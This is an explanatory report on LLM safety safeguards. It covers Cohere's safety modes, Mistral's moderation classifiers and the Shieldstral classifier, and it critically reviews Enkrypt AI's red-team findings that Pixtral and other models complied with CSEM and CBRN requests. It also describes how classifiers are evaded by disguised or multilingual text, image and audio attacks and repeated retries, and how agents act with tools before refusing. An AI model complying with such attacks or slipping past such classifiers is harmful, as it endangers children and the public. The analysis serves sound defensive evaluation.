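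Like safe_prompt, Cohere's modes add an instruction to the model's input. Cohere's instructions are much more specific and name the subjects to refuse and the ones to allow, so a deployer knows better what to expect, and a school and a publisher can choose different modes. But Cohere's documentation gives no refusal rates for either mode, so a customer can't tell from it how reliably the model follows the instructions. SimpleSafetyTests, which predates the modes, found that Mistral's vaguer prompt reduced the rate of unsafe answers by Cohere's Command model from 10% to 1%.

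Cohere originally let customers turn the modes off. It removed that choice starting with Command R7B, released in late 2024. Cohere also says its models have built-in protections that customers cannot adjust, which cover the worst harms, such as content that endangers children.

When a request includes tools or documents, Cohere applies contextual mode whatever mode the customer has chosen. A company might select strict mode for a customer-service assistant, connect the assistant to its help pages and get the looser contextual mode without noticing. Cohere also warns that it has not optimised the modes for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is switched on.

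These settings control requests that go through Cohere's servers. Anyone can also download the weights of its Command A+ model under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Cohere (2026) announced in May. People who run their own copy can leave out the safety instruction, as they can with Mistral 7B.

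## How does a separate moderation service work, and what does it miss?

Mistral replaced its safe_prompt option with configurable guardrails that use a moderation classifier. Unlike a safety prompt, a classifier lets the software block a message even if the main model would have answered it.

For each category of content, such as violence or self-harm, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. The classifier's maker or the deployer sets a threshold, and the software treats a score above it as a violation. In examples from Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a remark about the lovely day scores below 0.001 in every category, while a suggestion to start planning to take over the world scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content and 0.013 for violence. The suggestion is probably a joke, but a deployer who blocks everything above 0.5 would block it, because the classifier only estimates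 how well the words fit a category.

### From nine categories to eleven

Mistral launched its moderation service in November 2024 with nine categories, and said it already screened conversations in Le Chat, its own chatbot (Mistral, 2024). Six categories cover sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, and personal information such as home addresses. The other three cover detailed medical, financial and legal advice. Mistral counted unqualified advice among the harms that a model itself can cause. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer to a harmless question about a tax return can cost the user money.

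Mistral built the first version of its moderation service on Ministral 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The service could read only text, so it could not screen images sent to Mistral's Pixtral models, which outside testers red-teamed in 2025.

A deployer can send the service a single piece of text or a whole conversation. With a conversation, the classifier classifies the last message using the earlier ones as context. This matters because "How many should I take?" is an ordinary question after a message about vitamin tablets but alarming after one about wanting to die.

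Mistral released a new version on 12 March 2026. It has eleven categories, because Mistral split "dangerous and criminal" in two and added one for jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). According to its model card (Mistral, 2026), the new version is free and can process about 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel. It still classifies only text.

Mistral also widened the self-harm category. The older definition, still on Mistral's page for the 2024 version, covers content that promotes or encourages self-injury, suicide or eating disorders. The new one adds detailed methods, slang and statements of intent, so the service can now flag a message about planning suicide even if the user isn't encouraging anyone else.

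Some harms, such as misinformation and child sexual exploitation material, have no category of their own. The exploitation material would presumably count as both sexual and criminal content, so a deployer who runs an adult fiction service and switches off the sexual category would depend on the criminal category alone to catch it.

### What the custom guardrails check

A deployer can call the moderation service directly and write code to act on the scores. Mistral recommends a simpler option, custom guardrails, in which the deployer includes the rules in each request to a model on Mistral's servers. The rules set a threshold for each category, and a threshold of 1 turns a category off. For example, a medical information service could turn off the health category and keep a low threshold for self-harm.

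Mistral's server scores the user's request before the main model receives it. If a score crosses its threshold, the server blocks the request and returns error 403 ("forbidden") with a list of the categories that the request violated. In the documentation's example, the server blocks a request that scores 0.3 for sexual content because the threshold is 0.1. The deployer controls what the user then sees, which needs some thought for self-harm, since a bare error message is a poor reply to someone who has just written about suicide.

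The custom guardrails check only inputs, so they miss harmful responses to requests that look harmless. A user might ask for a joke and get a racist one, or ask for a summary of a long thread and get one that contains a stranger's phone number. A chatbot might respond to a vague message about feeling low by encouraging self-harm. If the classifier scores a harmful request too low and the main model answers it, no later check catches the answer.

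Deployers who want to screen answers have to send them to the moderation service themselves, and a Mistral tutorial shows one way to do this. The program asks the main model for three answers to a question, scores each, and keeps the one whose highest category score is lowest. If that score is still 0.2 or more, the user gets a stock refusal. The tutorial's code counts all nine of the original categories, so it could block sound medical advice. Mistral tells deployers to choose the categories that suit them. The method also generates and checks three answers for every question, and the user can't start reading until it finishes.

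The moderation service can also fail, and a setting called block_on_error determines what happens when it does. If the setting is on, Mistral's server blocks any request it could not check. If it is off, the request evidently goes to the main model unchecked, leaving the model's own refusal training as the only guardrail until the fault ends. Mistral turns the setting on in its example code. With it on, however, a fault in the moderation service makes the product unavailable to everyone, including the great majority of users whose requests are harmless. That may be more acceptable for a children's homework helper than for a tool that helps programmers find bugs.

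Deployers can attach guardrails to an agent, a model set up in advance for a particular job. These guardrails apply to every conversation with the agent unless a program sends different ones with a request. A mistake in one line of code can therefore weaken the guardrails for part of a product while the agent's own settings still look correct.

Thresholds can also go out of date. Mistral says it will keep improving the classifier and that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. The same threshold of 0.2 may let through different messages after an update.

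### One million requests

No classifier threshold separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, and when harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests can be harmless. In an illustrative case, a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests, or 900, and misses the other 100. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. Only about 8% of the 10,890 blocked requests are harmful.

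The deployer can move the threshold. The next table adds a lower and a higher one, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
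| High | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Each step down in threshold blocks more harmless requests for every extra harmful one it catches. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 200 more harmful requests and blocks about 45 more harmless ones for each. Going from the middle to the low one catches only 70 more and blocks about 570 more harmless ones for each. A deployer might accept that many wrongly blocked requests to catch threats of violence but not swearing, which is a good reason to set thresholds separately for each category.

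The deployer could also send flagged requests to human reviewers instead of blocking them, and the reviewers would undo most of the false alarms. At one minute each, the 10,890 requests flagged at the middle threshold would take about 180 hours to review.

Mistral reports that in its internal tests of the moderation service, recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 depending on the category. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. In the category with the lowest recall, the classifier missed about three harmful items in ten, but Mistral doesn't say which category that is.

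The precision figure is a poor guide to how a live service will perform, because precision depends on how common harmful items are. If half the requests in the example were harmful, as they might be in a test set, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged something. When one request in a thousand is harmful, it is right 8% of the time. A deployer who reads "0.8 to 1.0" and expects at least four out of five blocks to be correct may be expecting far too much.

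### Shieldstral

The hosted service uses Mistral's categories, which don't suit everyone. When Mistral AI published Shieldstral in August 2026, it pointed out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model, applies the deployer's own policy instead of Mistral's categories. Mistral offers no hosted version, but the model runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

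The yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", comes with an instruction from the deployer that sets the context and how strictly to judge. The content can be a user's request, a model's answer, both together, or an image.

Like any language model, Shieldstral assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software ignores every word except "yes" and "no" and computes:

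score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The software would flag this content because the default threshold is 0.5. The model is fast because it produces only one word, while some rival classifiers write paragraphs of reasoning first.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives the example of an educational platform for children that checks whether a request could produce something unsuitable for under-tens. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531, so the default threshold would block it and a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. In another example, an abusive message to one person scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group. The hate speech score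 is correctly low because the message doesn't mention any group.

Mistral trained the classifier to make that kind of distinction. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe having a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. For instance, a rewritten text might describe a physical assault but not a kidnapping. They then trained Shieldstral to answer "yes" to a question about the first rule and "no" to a question about the second for the same text. About 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples were of this kind, and most of the others came from public datasets.

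On a set of policies that differed from those in training, a version of Shieldstral trained only on public data had an F1 score of 61.1%. Adding the rewritten examples raised the score to 84.4%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

The policy is only a question, so its wording affects what the safeguard catches. A deployer who asks only about "physical violence" will not catch fraud. Mistral's model card for *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends a separate question for each policy. It also allows a single broad question, with the categories listed in the instruction. This takes less computation but doesn't tell the deployer which rule a message broke.

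### How Shieldstral did in tests

In Mistral's own tests, Shieldstral performed about as well as much larger classifiers. Its average F1 across the text benchmarks was 84.9%, the same as that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI with nearly seven times as many parameters. On images it averaged 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best classifier. OpenAI's classifier did better on unfamiliar policies, scoring 94.1% to Shieldstral's 91.3%. Shieldstral's weakest text result was on prompts from a multilingual benchmark called RTP-LX, where it scored 70.3% and a small classifier from Nvidia scored 86.1%.

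Two other companies have since tested Shieldstral, and both were promoting classifiers of their own. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 open classifiers, and Shieldstral came fourth overall. Its F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, was 61%, while Mistral had reported 84.1%. The gap more likely reflects a difference in method than an inflated claim by Mistral, because the other classifiers in both comparisons also scored much lower than in Mistral's tests, and Shieldstral still had the best ToxicChat score of the fifteen that the paper lists in detail.

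Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, tested Shieldstral for the AI company Reflection. On requests from WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, they got an F1 of 89.0%, close to Mistral's 88.1%. Shieldstral's F1 on requests was only 73.5% on Reflection's own benchmark, which deliberately includes harmless requests that sound suspicious and harmful ones that sound innocent.

Reflection's results also show the trade-off from the invented table above, this time with real data. When the researchers set the threshold so that Shieldstral flagged at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 40.4% of the harmful ones. With a limit of 10%, it caught 55.3%. At Mistral's default threshold, it flagged 17.4% of safe requests, and its F1 implies that it caught about 70% of the harmful ones. Most real traffic is easier to classify than these test requests, so a deployer should see fewer false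 alarms. Ovalle and colleagues gave Shieldstral a single policy covering 14 categories, and it might have done better with a separate question for each.

Shieldstral was better at judging answers, catching 65.7% of harmful ones with the same 5% limit. This is plausibly because a harmful answer contains the harmful material, while a request often leaves the person's purpose unclear. If so, a deployer who checks only requests is relying on the harder task.

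### Rival classifiers and an independent test

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, another open classifier, labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Deployers can choose to treat controversial content as a violation, which Alibaba calls strict mode. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard follows a written policy, as Shieldstral does, but reasons at length before giving a verdict.

*BELLS-O* (2026) is the most independent comparison of these rivals. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia worked on it with a French non-profit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, and don't sell classifiers. Their moderation results don't include Shieldstral or Mistral's hosted service. They used 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, and left out borderline cases.

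| Measure | Tester | Shieldstral | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, clear cases only | Waibl and colleagues | Not tested | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| Harmful answers caught, clear cases only | Waibl and colleagues | Not tested | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Harmful requests caught, at most 5% false alarms | Ovalle and colleagues | 40.4% | 43.2% | 66.1% |
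| Harmful answers caught, at most 5% false alarms | Ovalle and colleagues | 65.7% | 66.3% | 35.4% |

In the last two rows, OpenAI's classifier does better on requests than on answers, which is unusual. Ovalle and colleagues found that the scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 or 1, so many different thresholds have almost the same effect. By default, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 10% of safe answers. Reducing that to 5% required a much stricter threshold, which lowered the share of harmful answers it caught from about two-thirds to about one-third.

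Neither rival flagged any of the 300 harmless requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues. With so few requests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which would mean blocking about 13,000 harmless requests in the example of a million. The result also holds only for clear cases. On Reflection's benchmark, which has many borderline requests, Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 29.3% of the safe requests.

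Detection rates depend just as heavily on the test. Young (2025) tested ten open classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The two sets are not fully comparable, because nearly all the new prompts were harmful and the public ones included hundreds of harmless prompts, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Classifiers may have been trained on public benchmarks or very similar text.

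Mistral acknowledges on Shieldstral's model card that disguised text is another weakness. Oblakov and colleagues tested Shieldstral in Russian, one of the languages it supports, and found that it missed 13% of harmful requests in plain text and 24% when they disguised the text. False alarms rose from 4% to 8%.

Deployers may not need a specialised classifier. Waibl and colleagues also gave general-purpose models a short prompt asking whether each request was harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful requests with 0.3% false alarms, and Mistral's small Ministral 3B caught 92.9% with 1.7%. Ministral 3B did less well when checking answers, wrongly flagging 6.9% of the harmless ones. The main advantage of the specialised classifiers was speed. Qwen3Guard took about 0.2 seconds per request and gpt-oss-120b about 0.7, but part of the difference was network delay, because the researchers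 ran Qwen3Guard on their own machine and reached gpt-oss-120b over the internet.

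## What did the 2025 red-team report on Mistral's Pixtral models find?

In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, a Boston firm that sells security software for AI systems, red-teamed Mistral's Pixtral 12B and the larger Pixtral Large, which accept images as well as text. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful answers from a model. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that, on average, 68% of the prompts succeeded.

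Enkrypt's summary gave more prominence to another figure, saying the models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude to produce child sexual exploitation material (CSEM). The report is good evidence that the Pixtral models answered many plainly dangerous requests, but much weaker evidence of how much less safe they were than competing models.

### How Enkrypt ran the tests

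Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts about CSEM and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hazards. The CSEM prompts covered sexual acts involving minors, abuse material, blackmail and grooming. Enkrypt converted every prompt into an image paired with text. The models replied only in text, so the tests did not cover generating abusive images.

People then reviewed the answers. For CSEM, they looked for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage". This strict standard makes sense for the subject, but an answer could fail it without giving usable advice. In the heavily redacted CSEM examples that Enkrypt printed, both models complied and added a note about prevention or education. Enkrypt was right to count those answers as failures, since a reader can ignore the note. It did not report how many people judged each answer or how often they agreed.

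Enkrypt tested hosted versions of both models rather than running its own copies. It reached Pixtral Large through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models, and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. It did not state whether a safety prompt, moderation classifier or other filter was on. Mistral's safeguards were probably off, because customers had to ask for them, and in that case the rates describe the models' default behaviour. If a filter was running, a private copy without it could have done even worse.

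A deployer might have blocked many of the answers Enkrypt counted by sending them to Mistral's text-only moderation service, but Enkrypt did not test this.

Enkrypt also did not test any harmless prompts, so its results cannot show whether GPT-4o and Claude recognised the harmful requests or would have refused almost anything presented in the same unusual way.

### What "60 times" hides

The Pixtral models gave CBRN information in 90% of attacks. Enkrypt did not include a matching rate for CSEM in its written findings, but we can estimate one from the other figures. If the 68% average counts every prompt equally, 476 of the 700 prompts succeeded. About 180 of those were CBRN prompts, which leaves 296 of the 500 CSEM prompts, or 59%. If Enkrypt instead averaged the rates for the two subjects, the CSEM rate was 46%. Both estimates assume that the 90% applies to the two models together.

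Enkrypt reported the performance of GPT-4o and Claude only as ratios, which are unstable when the denominator is very small. If one model gives unsafe answers to 300 of 500 prompts and another to 5, the first is 60 times as likely to fail. If the second model fails on 10 prompts instead, the ratio drops to 30, although the first model is as dangerous as before and the second still refuses 98% of the time.

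Chance alone could produce a change of that size. A model that fails on 5 of 500 prompts could plausibly have a long-run failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. If another model fails 60% of the time, the ratio between them could be as low as 26 or as high as about 185. The ratio would also be 60 if one model failed 6% of the time and its rival 0.1%, which would be far less alarming.

The ratio still limits how often the rival models could have failed. No model can fail more than 100% of the time, so a rival that fails one-sixtieth as often can fail at most 1.7% of the time, or on 8 prompts in 500. At the estimated Pixtral rates, GPT-4o and Claude each failed on about four or five. If Enkrypt gave all the models the same prompts, the gap in CSEM failures was very large, whatever the exact multiple.

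The CBRN ratio is less reliable because Enkrypt gave two versions of it. The ratio is 40 in the report's summary and 18 in its findings, and Enkrypt AI (2025) gave a range of 18 to 40 in its press release. At a Pixtral failure rate of 90%, a ratio of 40 means the rivals failed on four or five of the 200 prompts, and a ratio of 18 means they failed on ten, so the discrepancy could be due to only five or six answers.

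Enkrypt did not explain the difference. It applied the ratio of 40 to both Pixtral models and the ratio of 18 to Pixtral Large alone, but this cannot account for the gap if the two models averaged 90%. Pixtral Large's rate would then be about 40%, and Pixtral 12B's would have to be nearly 140%. Perhaps one ratio compares Pixtral with GPT-4o and the other with Claude, though Enkrypt said each ratio applied to both.

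Enkrypt's report also names the Anthropic model inconsistently, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some places and as Claude 3 Sonnet, a model about a year older, in others. A copy of the announcement in National Law Review's *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* has Claude 3.7 Sonnet where the report's caption has the older name, so the caption is probably a mistake. Enkrypt also defined its CBRN test twice, once with radiological and nuclear subjects and once with cybersecurity in their place. The cybersecurity wording matches a passage in its January report on DeepSeek-R1 and looks like leftover text. These errors suggest that nobody checked the document closely before it was published, but they are no reason to think the Pixtral models refused more than Enkrypt reported.

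### The remedies Enkrypt recommended

Enkrypt advised developers and deployers to train models further on red-teaming prompts, test them continuously, add context-aware guardrails, monitor live use, and publish a summary of each model's risks. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but it also closely matches what Enkrypt sells, a platform that the company advertises as detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks.

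Enkrypt's commercial interest gives it a reason to choose alarming comparisons, though it does not make the test results wrong. The advice was not specific to Pixtral, since Enkrypt had printed almost the same checklist in its DeepSeek report. The Pixtral version still recommends training to make the model "less biased", although Enkrypt reported no test of bias in the Pixtral models.

Enkrypt said in its press release that it had tested several multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, and that any such model could have these problems. It then reported on two from Mistral and compared them only with closed models from much larger companies. That comparison doesn't show whether Pixtral was unusually permissive for an open-weight model.

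### How Mistral, Thorn and Amazon replied

A Mistral spokesperson said the company had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail, Davies reported in the Euronews article *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed Enkrypt's figures.

Mistral also called red-teaming for this kind of material essential and said it was partnering on it with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Thorn told Davies that the two were in discussions but were not working together on any red-teaming at the time. Mistral had joined Thorn in 2024 in committing to child-safety measures, but Thorn would know whether its staff were testing Mistral's models, so Mistral seems to have described a possible partnership as an existing one.

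In its published child-safety commitments, Mistral AI says it will "endeavor" to provide information about its models, including a section on the steps it takes to prevent their use for sexual harm against children. A detailed section would show outsiders what the company had tested before Enkrypt's tests. Stanford's assessors found a related commitment for Mistral Medium 3 but no specific measure to support it.

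Amazon, which hosted Pixtral Large, stressed collaboration on safety measures to protect users, according to a one-sentence summary by ITEdgeNews. None of the respondents announced that either model would be changed or withdrawn. Any later change to Amazon's or Mistral's own service would not have affected downloaded copies of Pixtral. Mistral AI released Shieldstral, its classifier for images and text, fifteen months after the report.

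### Enkrypt's earlier report on DeepSeek-R1

Enkrypt AI had published a similar report four months before the Pixtral one. In the summary of its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), the company said DeepSeek-R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. The full version, the *Red Teaming Report* (2025), also gives the underlying rate, so readers can calculate the rivals' rates.

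R1 produced harmful content in 45% of the tests, which covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and crime. Enkrypt put this at 11 times the rate of o1, 6 times that of Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 times that of GPT-4o, which implies failure rates of about 4%, 7.5% and 18% for those models. The summary gave only the comparison with o1, so people who read only the summary would not have learned that GPT-4o failed nearly one test in five.

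On some measures, R1 was hardly worse than its closed rivals. It produced insecure code in 78% of attacks, compared with an implied rate of about 62% for GPT-4o. It gave biased answers to 83% of prompts that asked it to link people from different groups with jobs, qualities or emotions. GPT-4o and o1 did about as badly, while Claude 3 Opus gave biased answers about a third as often.

In the CBRN test, R1 gave the requested information in 13% of attacks, twice the rate of GPT-4o and 3.5 times that of o1 and Claude 3 Opus. This rate is not comparable with Pixtral's 90%, because Enkrypt used no images with R1 and the R1 test covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. It is also unclear how severe the failures were. The CBRN answer that Enkrypt printed explains how a toxic agent affects cells and contains nothing about making or using it.

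### How ten models did on text prompts

Enkrypt's most careful work on the subject is *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, October 2025), which tested ten models using text alone. Six were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four were open-weight models, two from Meta, one from Cohere, and Mistral Small. The researchers used 200 prompts of their own and 180 from an existing benchmark. They sent each prompt to every model in three forms: a plain request, a disguised one and a more elaborate attack.

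Two raters judged the 11,400 answers, with an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This is a clear improvement on the Pixtral report, which has no such figure. The researchers acknowledged that their results were a snapshot from the second quarter of 2025 and that they could not publish all their prompts, which limits how far outsiders can check the work.

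Across all the models and methods, 57.1% of attempts succeeded. Mistral Small was the most vulnerable, with success rates of 89% to 96% depending on the method, and Claude Opus 4 was the least, with 2% to 28%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers to 27% of plain requests and 84% of the elaborate attacks. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, those figures were 17% and 86%.

Mistral Small was therefore about three times as likely as GPT-4.1 to answer a plain request. Under the elaborate attack, the two were nearly level, so GPT-4.1's refusals offered little protection against someone who knew how to attack a model. Claude Opus 4 held up much better, which shows that a closed model could resist strongly, but being closed did not guarantee it.

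Mistral Small's results also cast doubt on Enkrypt's explanation of the Pixtral failures. In the press release, the company attributed them to instructions hidden in images, not to harmful text. But it reported no results for the same requests typed as text, and Mistral Small answered 89% of plain text requests about CBRN. The images may therefore have contributed little to Pixtral's 90% rate. The models and prompts differed, so this is only a strong suspicion. If it is correct, an image filter would have missed much of the problem.

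The scoring was broad here too, as Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful material from the prompt. The rates therefore better reflect how often a model failed to refuse than how often it gave real help with a weapon.

Enkrypt had released an earlier version of this study with somewhat different results. CIO Influence's *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study* lists success rates for six of the ten models:

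| Model | Developer | Success rate in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | Mistral | 84.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 72.8% |
| Command A | Cohere | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 14.3% |

GPT-4.1, a closed model, did slightly worse than the open-weight models from Cohere and Meta. Magistral Medium, also closed, had the highest rate of all. This suggests that the weak refusals reflected how Mistral trained its models in general, not just the ones it released for download.

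The earlier version has its own errors. Enkrypt AI's *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models* gives the range across models as 18.9% to 84.3%, although Claude Opus 4's rate was below 18.9%. Its figure for GPT-4.1 is also hard to reconcile with the October paper. Even if GPT-4.1 had answered every disguised request, rates of 27% and 84% for the other two methods would give an average of only 70%. Both versions rank Claude first and Mistral last, and those rankings are safer to rely on than any single percentage.

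### GPT-4o under images and sound

The same month, Enkrypt researchers tested image inputs again and added audio in *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025). They retested GPT-4o, this time alongside open-weight models that accept images, but did not include Pixtral. The next table shows what Enkrypt's 2025 studies reported or implied about GPT-4o on CBRN requests.

| Date and type of input | GPT-4o | Another model in the same study |
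|---|---|---|
| January, text | About 6.5%, implied by a ratio | DeepSeek-R1, 13% |
| May, images and text | About 2% to 5%, implied by ratios | Pixtral models, 90% |
| October, images and text | Peak between 17% and 24% | Llama 4 models, up to 89% |
| October, audio | 74%, for an audio version of the model | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% |

If GPT-4o's failure rate on images was about 20%, Pixtral's 90% was four or five times as high, rather than 18 or 40 times. The October figure shows how much the headline ratio depended on the test Enkrypt gave GPT-4o in May, but it does not correct the May figure, because the prompts and methods had changed. The October figures also need some caution. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and their own image results contradict their claim in one passage that their strongest methods exceeded 70% on every model.

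The October study also includes the comparison with other open-weight models that was missing in May. On CBRN images, Llama 4 failed about as often as Pixtral had. GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did about as well as GPT-4o, although the researchers noted that both might have refused too readily. They accessed GLM-4.5V through Z.ai's servers, so a downloaded copy might behave differently.

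On CSEM, however, Llama 4 refused almost every plain-text request, and the more advanced methods succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time with images. Pixtral's estimated rate was around 50%. The October test had just 90 CSEM image prompts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Mistral could have trained an open-weight model to refuse far more of these requests than Pixtral did.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, did about as badly as Pixtral when it received the requests as audio. Under one audio method, it gave unsafe answers to 63.3% of the CSEM prompts, probably 19 of 30.

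## How do open-weight models behave without added safeguards in 2026?

Without added safeguards, startups' open-weight models vary widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. The evaluation company Arena gave the same requests to 15 open-weight models under the same conditions. In its results, published on 3 December 2026, one startup's model complied in 3.6% of runs and another's in 44.2%. Enkrypt's 2025 report had compared the Pixtral models only with closed rivals.

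### What the models did when they could act

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is best known for ranking models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Its safety ranking instead tests agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out a task, for example by running a program or editing a file. An agent that agrees to help with a fraud may therefore do some of the work itself.

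According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, Arena selected 735 requests that a model ought to refuse from 180,000 conversations between real users and AI models. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena put each request to every model five times, for 3,675 runs per model and about 55,000 in all. The runs took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection and no real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had helped.

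On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, whose weights Thinking Machines had held back for outside testing, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%. Inkling 2 Small complied about 130 times and M3.1 Flash about 1,620 times, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

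A deployer therefore learns very little about a model's default behaviour from knowing that it is open-weight or that a startup trained it. The low rates also show that a small company can release an open-weight model that refuses most such requests without an outside filter.

The models complied more often with fraud requests (18.9% of runs) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). In 2023, SimpleSafetyTests also found that Mistral 7B gave more unsafe answers on fraud than in any other area. One likely reason is that fraudulent messages look much like ordinary business writing. Mistral's refusal rate for cyber requests to Mistral Large 4 may therefore cover one of the model's stronger areas.

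Arena also looked at each model's first move. Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing something. A model that is going to refuse usually starts by saying so, so the first move may just reflect what the model was already likely to do. The figures therefore don't establish that agents should have to write before they act.

In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had used a tool. That first step may be harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but an agent with access to a real email account could send a message before it refuses to send any more. A moderation classifier that checks only the agent's final answer would classify it as a refusal and pass it, so anyone who deploys an agent also needs to check its actions before they take effect.

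Arena calls the ranking a preview. The rates would probably have been higher if a person had been there to press the agent further or rephrase a request. The lack of an internet connection could also have lowered them, since an agent might be willing to do something that it can't do offline. The ranking leaves out closed models, which Arena plans to test in the same way, so it does not show whether 15% is high or low for the industry.

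### The same request five times

A model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time, because the software normally picks each word partly at random from the model's list of likely words. In Arena's repeated runs, M3.1 Flash complied 44.2% of the time, but it complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries.

The second figure looks bad, yet it is much lower than simple arithmetic would predict. If a model complies with probability *p* on each try, and each try is independent of the others, the chance that it complies at least once in *n* tries is:

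1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying on each attempt, independent of the request and of earlier attempts, it would refuse five times in a row about 5.4% of the time (0.558⁵). It would therefore refuse all five attempts for about 40 of the 735 requests. It actually did so for about 233.

The prediction fails because it treats all requests as equally likely to succeed. The 44.2% is an average over requests that the model nearly always refuses and others that it usually carries out. For example, the model would match both of Arena's figures if it always refused 31% of the requests and complied with each of the rest 64% of the time. Other mixtures would also fit, but all would include a large group of requests that the model refuses fairly reliably.

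| | Complied, per run | At least once in five, if every request were equally likely to succeed | At least once in five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 95% | 68.3% |
| Average of 15 models | About 15% | At most 56% | 28.8% |

Even the most permissive model in the ranking had learned to refuse requests on some subjects. But five refusals in a row do not prove that it will always refuse, because a request that succeeds one time in ten would still fail five times in a row about 59% of the time.

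Tests that take only one answer to each request, as SimpleSafetyTests did, understate what a persistent user can get a model to produce. This is a bigger problem for downloaded models than for hosted ones, because no provider can cut off someone who repeats a request a thousand times on a private machine.

### Open and closed models on one scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published a ranking called the Safety Index on 1 December. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the index, which covered 56 models at launch, including closed ones. The index uses five sets of test requests. Four are versions of public benchmarks, including OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting round them.

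A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests alone. The index is therefore a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers. The refusal rate gets more weight, on the grounds that the harms are severe.

Two different models can get the same score this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the score were a weighted average in which the refusal rate for harmful requests counted double. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 70) / 3, or about 87. A model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered every harmless one would also score about 87. The first might suit a service for children and the second a company of security researchers, so a deployer should look at the two rates separately.

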